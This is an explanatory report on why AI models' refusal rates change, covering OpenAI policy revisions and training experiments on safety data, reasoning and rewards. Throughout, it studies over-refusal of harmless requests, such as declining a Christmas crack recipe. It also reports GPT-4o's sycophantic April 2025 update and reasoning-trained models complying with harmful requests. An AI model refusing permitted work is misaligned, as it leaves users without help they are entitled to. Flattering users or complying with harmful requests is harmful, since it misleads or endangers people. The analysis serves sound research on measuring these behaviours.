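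Comparing a single rule across two versions of a policy can be misleading, as OpenAI's rule on illegal activity shows. In 2024 it told the model not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. The corresponding 2025 rule covers only what the model itself does, such as producing illegal content or taking illegal actions, but a separate rule prohibits facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour, so much of the old prohibition moved there. A tester who missed the separate rule would conclude that the model may now help users commit crimes. If they predicted a large rise in such help and didn't find it, they might wrongly blame training for failing to carry out the policy.

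For sensitive content the change was more real. The 2024 draft generally kept erotica and extreme gore out of the model's replies as not safe for work. In 2025 OpenAI divided difficult material into three classes:

- prohibited content, which covers only sexual content involving minors and which the model may not produce even by transforming text that the user supplies;
- restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, which the model may transform (for example, translate) but not supply;
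- sensitive content, including erotica and gore, which it may produce in appropriate contexts.

From this version, we can predict that refusals to write a gory scene for a novel or to translate a user's own text containing restricted material will fall, while refusals to supply hazardous information will not change.

OpenAI also meant the "Stay in bounds" section to cover every reason its models should refuse a user or developer. If a model starts refusing something for which the section gives no reason, the refusal is an over-refusal by OpenAI's own account, and the absence of a rule counts against a deliberate change. But in March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and doesn't contain every internal policy distinction. A filter can therefore block a request for a reason that isn't in "Stay in bounds" without contradicting the section.

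OpenAI did not publish a matching test of refusals for the February revision. It compared its current models with its best system of May 2024 on a set of difficult prompts, but it reported only general adherence to the Spec and attributed most of the improvement to better alignment rather than to the new rules. It gave no separate figures for the topics where it had loosened the rules and those where it had not. The revision is good evidence that OpenAI wanted fewer refusals of certain kinds, but we can infer little from it about how many disappeared as a result.

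### Later versions, and what their dates can't show

OpenAI summarises the next revisions in its release notes. The table lists the parts that relate to refusals and what a tester would expect from each.

| Version | Relevant change | Expected effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Safe completion replaces the earlier refusal style | Fewer flat refusals, more partial answers |
| October 27, 2025 | Self-harm section extends to delusions and mania; new section on emotional reliance | More caution on these subjects |
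| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | More refusals for teenagers only |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer rules on relational interactions with teenagers | Little change for adults |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; most style rules removed | Probably little change |

The dates in the first column don't reliably show when behaviour changed. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to use safe-completions when it released the model in August 2025, but didn't add them to the Spec until September 12. A tester who used the Spec's date would put GPT-5 in the "before" group and could mistake a deliberate change for an accident, even though OpenAI had described the new training in the GPT-5 system card at release. OpenAI also announced on October 3 that it was updating GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, but didn't extend the Spec's guidance on mental health until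 October 27. In both cases, the evidence that the change was deliberate is the document that came with the model.

The principles for teenagers also put existing practice into writing. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI wrote that these principles had guided its earlier work, including the protections for users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up. The principles require the model to refuse, among other things, sexualized or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers, so a tester could still compare its responses to the same roleplay requests from teenage and adult accounts before and after the change. The adult accounts would need verified ages, because OpenAI applies the rules for teenagers whenever it isn't confident about someone's age, and adults misclassified as teenagers would hide part of the difference.

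Sometimes the text changes before the models do. OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its current models didn't fully reflect the new version and was still exploring ways to train them in its five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says the principles were already in the document and the new structure gives the reasons behind them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The revision could still affect some refusals because it adjusts certain defaults, but a test run the following week would mostly have measured models trained under earlier versions.

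Deleted rules can be misread in the same way. OpenAI removed guidance written for models that didn't yet reason before answering. According to its March 2026 account, the Spec once advised models to show their work on hard calculations, which newer models learn to do without the advice. A deletion may therefore mean that OpenAI now allows the opposite behaviour, or that it no longer needs to ask for the original one.

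Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's notices, lists an update to GPT-6 on the same day as the October 2026 revision. The update made replies shorter and less flattering for free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who weren't signed in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. If refusals had changed that week on free accounts but not on Plus, the model update would be a more likely cause than the Spec, which applies to both.

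Other changes appear in OpenAI's release notes but not in the Spec. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model, and in January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. Either change could alter refusals, though neither was a decision to refuse more or less.

### The image rules of March 2025

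On March 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with a new image generator based on GPT-4o and published *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Later that week, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, explained the policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm, and said it had led to more permissive policies.

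| Content | Before | From March 2025 | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Measures meant to block every image of them | Allowed within the general rules, unless the person opts out | Fall |
| Making a person heavier, or their eyes "look more Asian" | Refused without clear guidelines | No longer treated as offensive in itself | Fall |
| Hate symbols | Not stated | Allowed in critical, educational or neutral contexts without clear praise of extremism | Probably fall |
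| Editing uploaded photorealistic images of children | Not stated | Forbidden at launch | No fall |
| Style of a living artist | Not stated | Refused | No fall |

The change for public figures is the clearest because OpenAI described its old policy, its new one and its reason for the change, which was to allow educational, historical, satirical and political images. Jang added that the company didn't want to judge who was important enough for special protection, so it let people who could appear in the images decide for themselves. The record is less complete for hate symbols because neither text includes the old rule. OpenAI did say that it was treating borderline violent and abusive images more permissively than under DALL·E, which makes a loosening likely for hate symbols too.

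Accounts differ on why the model used to refuse requests to change physical features. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that earlier policies had blocked requests to make someone heavier. Jang says the model had refused such requests without clear guidelines, unintentionally implying that these features were offensive. If she is right, nobody had decided on the old refusals, and the 2025 change deliberately corrected an accident. However, the addendum doesn't mention physical features, and Jang's post came out a few days after the launch, so the change just misses the deadline for a deliberate change, read strictly. It would be silly to call the change an accident, but the documentary evidence is weaker than for public figures.

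The rule on living artists is a useful comparison because a model that had simply become more willing to draw anything would also have become more willing to imitate them. OpenAI wrote that it had "added a refusal" for such requests, but The Decoder reported that artists' names were "still" blocked, which implies that they had been blocked before. We can therefore safely predict only that refusals shouldn't fall, not that they should rise. The Decoder also found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to make images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and cited copyright. OpenAI allowed the styles of studios, so these were over-refusals, although the release's main changes were deliberate.

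Jang justified the new approach by arguing that AI companies are bad at foreseeing what people will want to make. She said they tend to weigh small everyday benefits, such as a better meme, against the worst imaginable misuse, and rarely count what is lost when a useful image never gets made. She also credited better technical controls, which let the company refuse some uses of a swastika without refusing them all. For minors, OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever there was doubt.

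The Decoder suspects that competition and politics also played a part, pointing to the near absence of image restrictions in xAI's Grok 3 and to shifting American attitudes to content moderation. That is plausible, and OpenAI itself lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the Model Spec. The change would still count as a policy decision even if OpenAI made it under such pressure.

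### How much the image generator still refused

OpenAI tested the new generator with its filters alone, and then with the filters plus the chat model, which can decline a request before image generation starts. An automated grader scored the results on two metrics: not_unsafe, the share of cases in which the system produced nothing the policy forbids, and not_overrefuse, how often the system did not refuse a request the policy allows. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the error rates below.

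| Test prompts | Layers active | Forbidden output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

Letting the chat model refuse cut forbidden output by about a third on the outside testers' prompts, but more than doubled over-refusal. The two rates may be based on different numbers of prompts, so a percentage point of one can't be treated as equal to a percentage point of the other. On the realistic prompts, letting the chat model refuse made almost no difference to either rate. The outside testers were trying to break the safeguards, and many of their allowed requests presumably resembled forbidden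 ones. A cautious chat model tends to wrongly refuse allowed requests of that kind.

The breakdown by subject is more awkward for OpenAI. On the testers' prompts for violent, abusive or hateful images, over-refusal was 8.3% with the filters alone and 20.5% with the chat model. For erotic images it rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. So the chat model added the most over-refusal in an area that OpenAI said it was loosening. OpenAI puts the chat model's refusals down to its safety training, and one explanation is that this training still reflected older, stricter habits. Another is that scenes of violence are simply harder to judge from a short request. The addendum doesn't settle which is right, but either way the company had changed its policy on violent images further than its chat model had followed. (A third subject, illicit instructions, had only 25 human-written prompts, too few to say much.)

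None of this measures a change in refusals, because OpenAI published no refusal figures for DALL·E 3 on the same prompts. It did compare the two generators on demographic bias, so a comparison of refusals was presumably possible. Refusals to depict public figures almost certainly fell, because OpenAI went from trying to block every such image to allowing most of them. The published figures can't show how much those refusals fell, or whether refusals also fell for content whose rules stayed the same.

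### Where the image rules stand now

The latest safety document for images is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated September 8. In it, OpenAI doesn't repeat the March 2025 permissions or say whether public figures can still opt out. It lists fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, along with religious figures, among the subjects its safeguards should cover. It also names more realistic deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, as a new danger and says that such images violate its usage policies. None of this contradicts the decision to allow images of adult public figures, since that decision never covered deceptive or sexual images, but the emphasis has moved from creative freedom to the risk of fakes.

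The safety layers have changed more visibly. In 2025 the main chat model checked requests first. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI described safety classifiers that refuse requests before they reach the image model. For Images 2.5, a language model runs policy checks at that stage, and then a separate reasoning model inspects the input text and images and the finished image. The chat model's written refusals alone are therefore a poor basis for comparing the three generators.

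The rate of blocked requests can also fall without any loosening of the rules, if a model produces harmless images more often. OpenAI ran the same difficult prompts, all designed to produce forbidden images, through Images 2.0 and the two models behind Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare. The safeguards blocked 23.1% of the prompts for Images 2.0, 21.9% for Sunburst and 19.2% for Flare. For hateful images the drop was steeper, from 16.9% to 11.9% and 10.1%. Over the same tests, the share of hate prompts that ended in a harmless image rose from 82.7% to 87.7% for Sunburst and 89.5% for Flare, while the share that ended in a forbidden one stayed at 0.36%. The new models apparently responded to more of the bad requests with acceptable images, so the filters had less to block.

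OpenAI used McNemar's test for these comparisons, and the changes in hate blocks pass the usual threshold for significance. However, it didn't correct for making about sixty comparisons, and roughly three would be expected to pass by chance. The test set also contains only prompts written to elicit forbidden images, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. OpenAI published an over-refusal figure in March 2025. Without one for 2026, nobody outside the company can say whether the generator has become more or less likely to refuse ordinary requests, such as for a picture of a politician or of a swastika for a history lesson.

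### Blocking biology and cybersecurity requests

The Images 2.5 card also records a decision to tighten restrictions. OpenAI tested whether the models could answer biology and cybersecurity questions by writing the answers into images, and found them below its threshold for "High" capability in both fields. It still applied the biological safeguards for a High model, as it had with Images 2.0. The reasoning model checks every input and output against an image-specific version of OpenAI's biological safety policy, and generation stops if the model flags anything.

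If a biology student finds that ChatGPT now refuses to draw a diagram, this kind of document would help trace the refusal to a policy decision. It was published with the release, and it identifies the subject affected, whether the rules became stricter or looser, and which part of the system changed. It doesn't show how often the monitor wrongly flags acceptable images. OpenAI says that the monitor's precision (the share of flagged images that break the policy) and recall (the share of policy-breaking images that it flags) are comparable to those of its text filters, but gives no numbers for either.

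In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI published error rates for a safeguard that can cause over-refusals. To enforce its ban on editing photos of children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploaded images into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else, and tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases. In a test of nearly 4,000 images, it caught 97% of the photorealistic children. But one in five of the images it labelled "child" was something else, and 22% of the photorealistic adults didn't get the "adult" label. OpenAI warned that young-looking adults might be misclassified. If such an error stops an adult from editing a photo of herself, that is an over-refusal, because the policy allows the edit. OpenAI can't have chosen each mistake, but it deliberately made the classifier cautious, and it knew about such errors and accepted them.

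OpenAI requires users to get approval before using its text models for some biology and cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 7, 2026 announces two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders working on systems they have explicit authority to test. Blue, which covers most defensive work, gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding vulnerabilities. Releasebot reproduces OpenAI's October 30 notice about GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for multistep work in the life sciences. The model is available to a limited set of approved research customers but not in ordinary chats, and approval for the less restricted Rosalind Discovery doesn't extend to it.

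These written decisions about access complicate any claim that a model "refuses biology". A tester with an ordinary account can measure what most people experience but will miss any loosening for approved users. A restricted product also doesn't prove that the general model now refuses the same work. OpenAI's summaries of the August and October revisions of the Model Spec don't mention biology or cybersecurity, so someone who compared only those summaries would miss these decisions.

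In the RefusalBench comparison, refusals of harmless biology prompts jumped between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Attributing that jump to a decision by Anthropic requires the same kind of evidence. The decision would have to apply only to 4.7, or more strictly to 4.7 than to 4.6, so a standing policy against biological weapons wouldn't be enough to explain the change.

The decision would also have to concern biology. A new block on cybersecurity requests would not account for the rise, even if its date matched the release of Opus 4.7. A biology policy that Anthropic introduced with a later model would come too late. The best match would be a statement, published by the release of 4.7, that Anthropic was blocking a wider area of biology and expected this to block some legitimate work. The rise would then be deliberate, including much of the over-refusal. If the statement covered only dangerous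 biology, the rise would be a mixed case.

All of RefusalBench's prompts are about biology, so it can't show whether refusals also rose in other subjects. If Opus 4.7 also refused more harmless requests about chemistry or computer security, a general increase in caution would become more likely, and a decision about biology would explain less of the rise. The benchmark links the extra refusals to a version of Claude but not to a decision, so on this evidence their cause is unknown.

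## How a training run changes refusals that nobody meant to change

If no written decision explains a change in refusals, the next place to look is the training run. Developers rarely let outsiders see how they trained a commercial model, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train an open model several times, varying only one part of the training. These experiments can show that this part can affect refusals, but not that it did so in a particular release of ChatGPT or Claude.

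### The amount and balance of safety data

Safety examples teach a model to refuse, and a developer that adds more of them may also get refusals it didn't want. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, describes an early test. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. Meta scored the models' replies with reward models instead of counting violations. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat.

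Adding safety data also increased false refusals, Meta's term for over-refusals. On ordinary prompts they stayed very rare, rising from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they look dangerous, they rose from 15% to 27%. When someone asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, which is a sweet, the model declined on the grounds that crack is an illegal drug. The amount of safety data needed to change the model's response also varied by prompt. In Meta's examples, the model first objected to writing jokes for a comedy roast when it was trained on 25% of the safety data, but it still played someone with strong opinions about pizza until it was trained on all of it.

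The balance of training examples can matter more than their number. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers, in their first attempt, accidentally trained a model to refuse every harmless prompt in the test set. They used human ratings of replies to safety-related prompts, which made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. They had asked raters to collect diverse replies, but hadn't told them how often to include a refusal of a harmless prompt and mark it down. Only a third of the harmless prompts had such an example, so the data contained three times as many refusals with good ratings as refusals with bad ones.

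This is a clear example of a training side effect, since the team's policy told the model to answer those prompts. The model that refused everything got a perfect safety score, so a test with only harmful prompts would not have revealed the problem. The team then added a low-rated refusal to the training data for every harmless prompt, and the next model no longer refused everything.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar results in more recent experiments. When safety training included no harmless examples, attacks succeeded only 1.3–2.0% of the time, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding harmless examples substantially reduced this over-refusal but raised the success rate of attacks to 4.0–7.3%. Increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 1,000 raised over-refusal only slightly.

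In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), more data had the opposite effect from the one in Llama 2. Enlarging the training set from 500 examples to 3,000 nearly eliminated over-refusal. The paper hypothesizes that the larger set covered a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests, so the model learned to tell them apart. So knowing that a developer has added safety data isn't enough to predict whether its next model will refuse more harmless requests, because the effect depends on what the new examples contain. Meta added borderline prompts with helpful replies for this reason, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

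### Alarming words and stock apologies

The Christmas crack refusal is an example of what *XSTest* (2023), which introduced the test set of that name, calls lexical overfitting, where a model has learned to associate refusals with particular words instead of with harm. The Llama 2 models were ten times bigger than the Mistral models and generally more capable, but they refused more of the XSTest prompts. Even GPT-4 occasionally failed, for instance by refusing to give Samsung's customer service email address.

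That was in 2023. The commercial models in Jordan's tests rarely refused XSTest prompts, but some still refused many of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Developers may have fixed only the most familiar cases of models refusing harmless prompts.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced part of the problem to the wording of refusals in the training data. They took 256 safety examples and split each reply into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons for it. Then they trained the same open models on different versions of those replies, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

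| Safety replies used in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal first, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons first, then refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |

The model trained on refusals followed by reasons wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone explained it and still warned against blowing up a house. The model answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts when trained on reasons that named the act, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when trained on reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior".

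Kim and Kim conclude that a stock opening teaches the model to react to superficial cues. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B, where dropping the stock refusal raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 49% to 75%. It also raised compliance with the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct from zero to 6%. These are small models with very little safety training, so the effect in a commercial model could be much weaker. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives some independent support. It reports that false refusals by Llama-2-7B fell consistently, while safety held, as the share of safety examples that include a reflection on the request rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

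All the versions of the training data in Kim and Kim's experiment contain refusals of the same requests, so they reflect the same policy. But the refusals are worded differently, and the share of harmless prompts answered nearly doubled between versions. Companies also make rules about the wording of refusals. Meta, for example, wrote a guideline on refusal tone for Llama 3 and checked all new safety data against it. Such a guideline could change which requests the model refuses, even though it appears to concern only tone.

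Some evidence also suggests how a change aimed at one subject might spread to others. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that removing this direction disables refusal entirely. If refusals of erotica and bomb recipes both depend on it, training that weakens it to allow erotica could easily weaken refusals of bomb recipes too. This is an inference, and the paper found that refusal is less neatly localised in the four open reasoning models it examined.

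### Harmless training that wears refusals down

A model can also lose refusals during training that has nothing to do with safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can happen when customers adapt a finished model. Training on harmful examples weakened refusals the most, but training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them.

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, a finding that *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also summarises. A model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse. If later training consists of thousands of replies that go straight to the answer, the model may stop beginning with apologies, and little else would make it refuse.

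This applies most directly when training continues from a model that already refuses. But OpenAI starts its ChatGPT updates from a pre-trained base model, so an update may have no existing refusal behavior to weaken. The nearest equivalent would be adding other training data while the amount of safety data stays fixed. Harmless training also doesn't always reduce refusals. Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for helpfulness, without any safety data, made their model safer, perhaps because it also encouraged politeness.

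### Learning to reason

The clearest recent case of harmless training weakening refusals is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three public reasoning models with Qwen-32B-instruct, the ordinary chat model all three were made from. They sent each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. They then safety-trained each reasoning model on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs a short, fixed thought with an immediate refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

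| Share of answers judged harmful | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% |
| After DirectRefusal training | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| After SafeChain training | 30.8% | 42.1% | 30.5% |

Harmful answers increased in all three models, but by very different amounts, so the choice of reasoning data probably matters a great deal. The absolute figures may overstate under-refusal, because one of the answers that Huang and colleagues present as harmful gives the Spanish equivalent of "the f word", which many developers would allow.

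Huang and colleagues don't report over-refusal, but others have measured it in similar models. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that models trained only on general reasoning data answer most harmless prompts that look dangerous and do very badly on safety tests. *Reasoning Structure Matters* describes the same combination and attributes it to a habit of solving whatever problem the user sets, harmful or not. So reasoning training seems to reduce refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous, as happens in the threshold model when the threshold for refusing goes up.

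Safety training meant to repair this damage can then overshoot. DirectRefusal training brought s1.1-32B's harmful answers almost to zero but cut its average score on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. SafeChain lowered the score by only seven points, but it left far more harmful answers and didn't help LIMO at all. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports pronounced over-refusal in most models after safety training. A developer that adds reasoning in one release and repairs the damage in the next could therefore make refusals fall and then rise, without intending the fall or the full size of the rise.

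A model's refusals may also come to depend on how it reasons. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes an experiment that fixed the reasoning text and then sampled the final answer repeatedly. The answers varied much less between refusing and complying, so much of the decision must come from the reasoning. New training that changes how a model reasons about a request, even if it only shortens the reasoning, could change whether the model refuses.

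### Following instructions more strictly

Training a model to follow instructions more closely could make it refuse more or less, depending on the instructions. The evidence for this is less direct than it is for reasoning. *XSTest* reports that adding or removing a safety-focused system prompt drastically changed the behaviour of the Llama 2 and Mistral models, with no change to their weights. Meta saw something similar when it put a cautious instruction in front of ordinary prompts. The model overemphasised the instruction and declined to discuss why people might think the user likes fried chicken.

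Suppose a developer leaves a cautious sentence in its system prompt and releases a model that follows system prompts more closely. Refusals would rise even though neither the rules nor the prompt changed. If the prompt instead told the model to be as helpful as possible, refusals would probably fall. This complicates the advice to use the same system prompt for both releases, because the prompt can affect the newer one more. Also testing both releases without a system prompt would show how much of the change depends on the prompt.

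### Rewards that pull against each other

Adding a new reward can weaken a restraint that an old reward was maintaining. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That case involved flattery rather than refusals, so it is evidence only about the mechanism.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and started withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of the user and the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes unintended side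 effects to desirable qualities such as trying to be useful or supportive.

OpenAI's review before the launch missed the problem. It had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive numbers. The same kind of trial could miss a drop in refusals, since users who get what they asked for have little reason to complain.

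A small calculation shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose a model can either decline a forbidden request or answer it. The primary reward gives 1.0 for declining and 0.6 for answering. Two new rewards, both based on user approval, give 0.2 for declining and 0.9 for answering. If the developer tests one new reward with 20% of the total weight, declining gets

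0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

and answering gets 0.66, so declining still wins. The other new reward passes the same test. With both included, the primary reward has only 60% of the weight. Declining now gets 0.68 and answering gets 0.72. Real training shifts probabilities more gradually than this, but nobody in the example changed a rule about refusals, or even the primary reward.

Mu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the mix of rewards changes refusals. One of their reward models had learned from outdated safety data, and the chatbot they trained with it refused too many harmless requests. Adding a second reward based on current rules reduced those refusals by about 10 percentage points. The same addition reduced them by about 16 points when the reward model had learned from the repaired human ratings. The researchers wanted this effect, but it would have been just as large if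 they had added the reward for another reason.

### Rule-Based Rewards

That second reward is the method their paper proposes, and it is meant to hold over-refusal and under-refusal down at the same time. The idea is to break the policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental toward the user" or "complies with the request". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Whether a statement counts for or against the reply depends on the request, so an apology is good in reply to a request for malware and bad in reply to a harmless question. The total reward for a reply *c* to a prompt *p* is

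*R*(*p*, *c*) = *R*₀(*p*, *c*) + *w*₁*φ*₁(*p*, *c*) + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ(*p*, *c*)

where *R*₀ is the ordinary helpfulness reward, each *φ* is a feature the grader supplies (mostly those probabilities) and each *w* is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each prompt whose correct ranking they knew. For each pair of replies they computed a penalty,

max(0, 1 + *R*(worse reply) − *R*(better reply))

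and chose the weights that made the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty disappears once the better reply leads by at least one point. Because the rules enter the reward directly, the method avoids the accident with the unbalanced ratings. If the model refuses a harmless request during training, the reward for that reply drops at once.

The researchers compared three versions of a large model. For the first two columns, team members judged replies without knowing which version had written them. The last column uses the team's automatic grader on 790 prompts that a filter had marked as unsafe in real chat logs.

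| Safety training | Unsafe replies, mixed test | Over-refusals | Unsafe replies, unsafe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human ratings | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Rule-Based Rewards removed most of the over-refusal that came with human ratings and most of the unsafe replies that came with no safety training. The paper's main score, which combines the two rates with equal weight, is 97.1 for Rule-Based Rewards and 91.7 for human ratings. But the model with no safety training scores 95.8, which is a reason to doubt the score. Most prompts in the mixed test were harmless, so even that model looks fairly safe on it. On unsafe prompts alone, the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards gave unsafe replies to about 4%, and the model trained on human ratings to almost none. A developer that worries mainly about dangerous answers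 might reasonably prefer human ratings and accept the over-refusals.

The method can also change refusals by accident. When the researchers used smaller graders, which were much worse at judging the statements, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal increased. A company that switched to a smaller grader to save money could make its model refuse more without changing any rule.

### Safe-completions

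OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to decide whether to refuse makes it depend too much on how innocent the request sounds. They gave o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

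Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe-completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously unsafe reply has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it gets little reward. The model usually gets the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows.

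The product can still give a slightly unsafe reply a higher reward than a safe one, though. Suppose a careful general answer gets *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. If adding a slightly unsafe detail raises *h* to 0.9 and lowers *s* only to 0.7, the reward becomes 0.63, so training would favour the reply with that detail. A model trained with this reward would probably make mild mistakes more readily than severe ones.

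The reported results are consistent with that. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of models meant to differ only in their kind of safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was clearly benign or clearly malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity.

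Human reviewers compared the matched pair on 2,000 random prompts from the same pool. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the other replies as safe. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings measure whether the replies seem reasonable to outsiders, not whether they follow the policy.

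### Counting refusals after safe-completions

Safe-completions is also a policy decision, and it makes refusal counts before and after GPT-5 hard to compare because it can raise the refusal rate for some prompts and lower it for others. When asked the innocent version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declines to give the figures, points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for the user's supplier. This looks like a new refusal because o3 answered in full. Conversely, GPT-5 may respond with a general overview to a request that o3 refused outright, and the tester may count this as an answer.

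Helpfulness scores can also rise without the model disclosing more information. On the four-point scale that Yuan and colleagues used, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and a reply with concrete alternatives can score 3. In the matched pair, safe-completion training raised the average on malicious prompts by more than a point, but the model may have withheld the same information as before and declined in a more useful way.

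OpenAI also rewrote the rule itself. Under its old policy on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use. If GPT-5 answers a question about car theft that o3 refused, the cause could be the new rule, the new training method or one of the many other differences between the two models. Such a fall in refusals would be deliberate to the extent that it follows from the new rule. But OpenAI also reported some regressions for one of the GPT-5 models, and any increase in content that the new rule still forbids would be unintended.

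It helps to ask whether each reply includes something the rules forbid and whether it leaves out something they allow, instead of recording only whether it is a refusal. Each question has the same meaning for o3 and GPT-5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a general move in training research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives, so the questions are needed for other companies' models too.

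### Signs of each mechanism

The experiments suggest what to look for when the training data is secret.

| Mechanism | Content that moves | Likely direction | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much or unbalanced safety data | Harmless requests close to forbidden ones | More refusals | Little change in average helpfulness |
| Surface cues | Harmless requests with alarming words | More refusals | Different wording of refusals |
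| Harmless further training | Forbidden requests on many subjects | Usually fewer refusals | Improvement in whatever skill the training taught |
| Competing rewards | Requests where the new reward favours a different reply | Fewer refusals if the reward is user approval | More agreement and flattery |
| Reasoning training | Both forbidden and harmless requests | Fewer refusals | Better reasoning, longer thinking |
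| Stricter instruction-following | Whatever the system prompt mentions | Depends on the prompt | Closer obedience to unrelated instructions |

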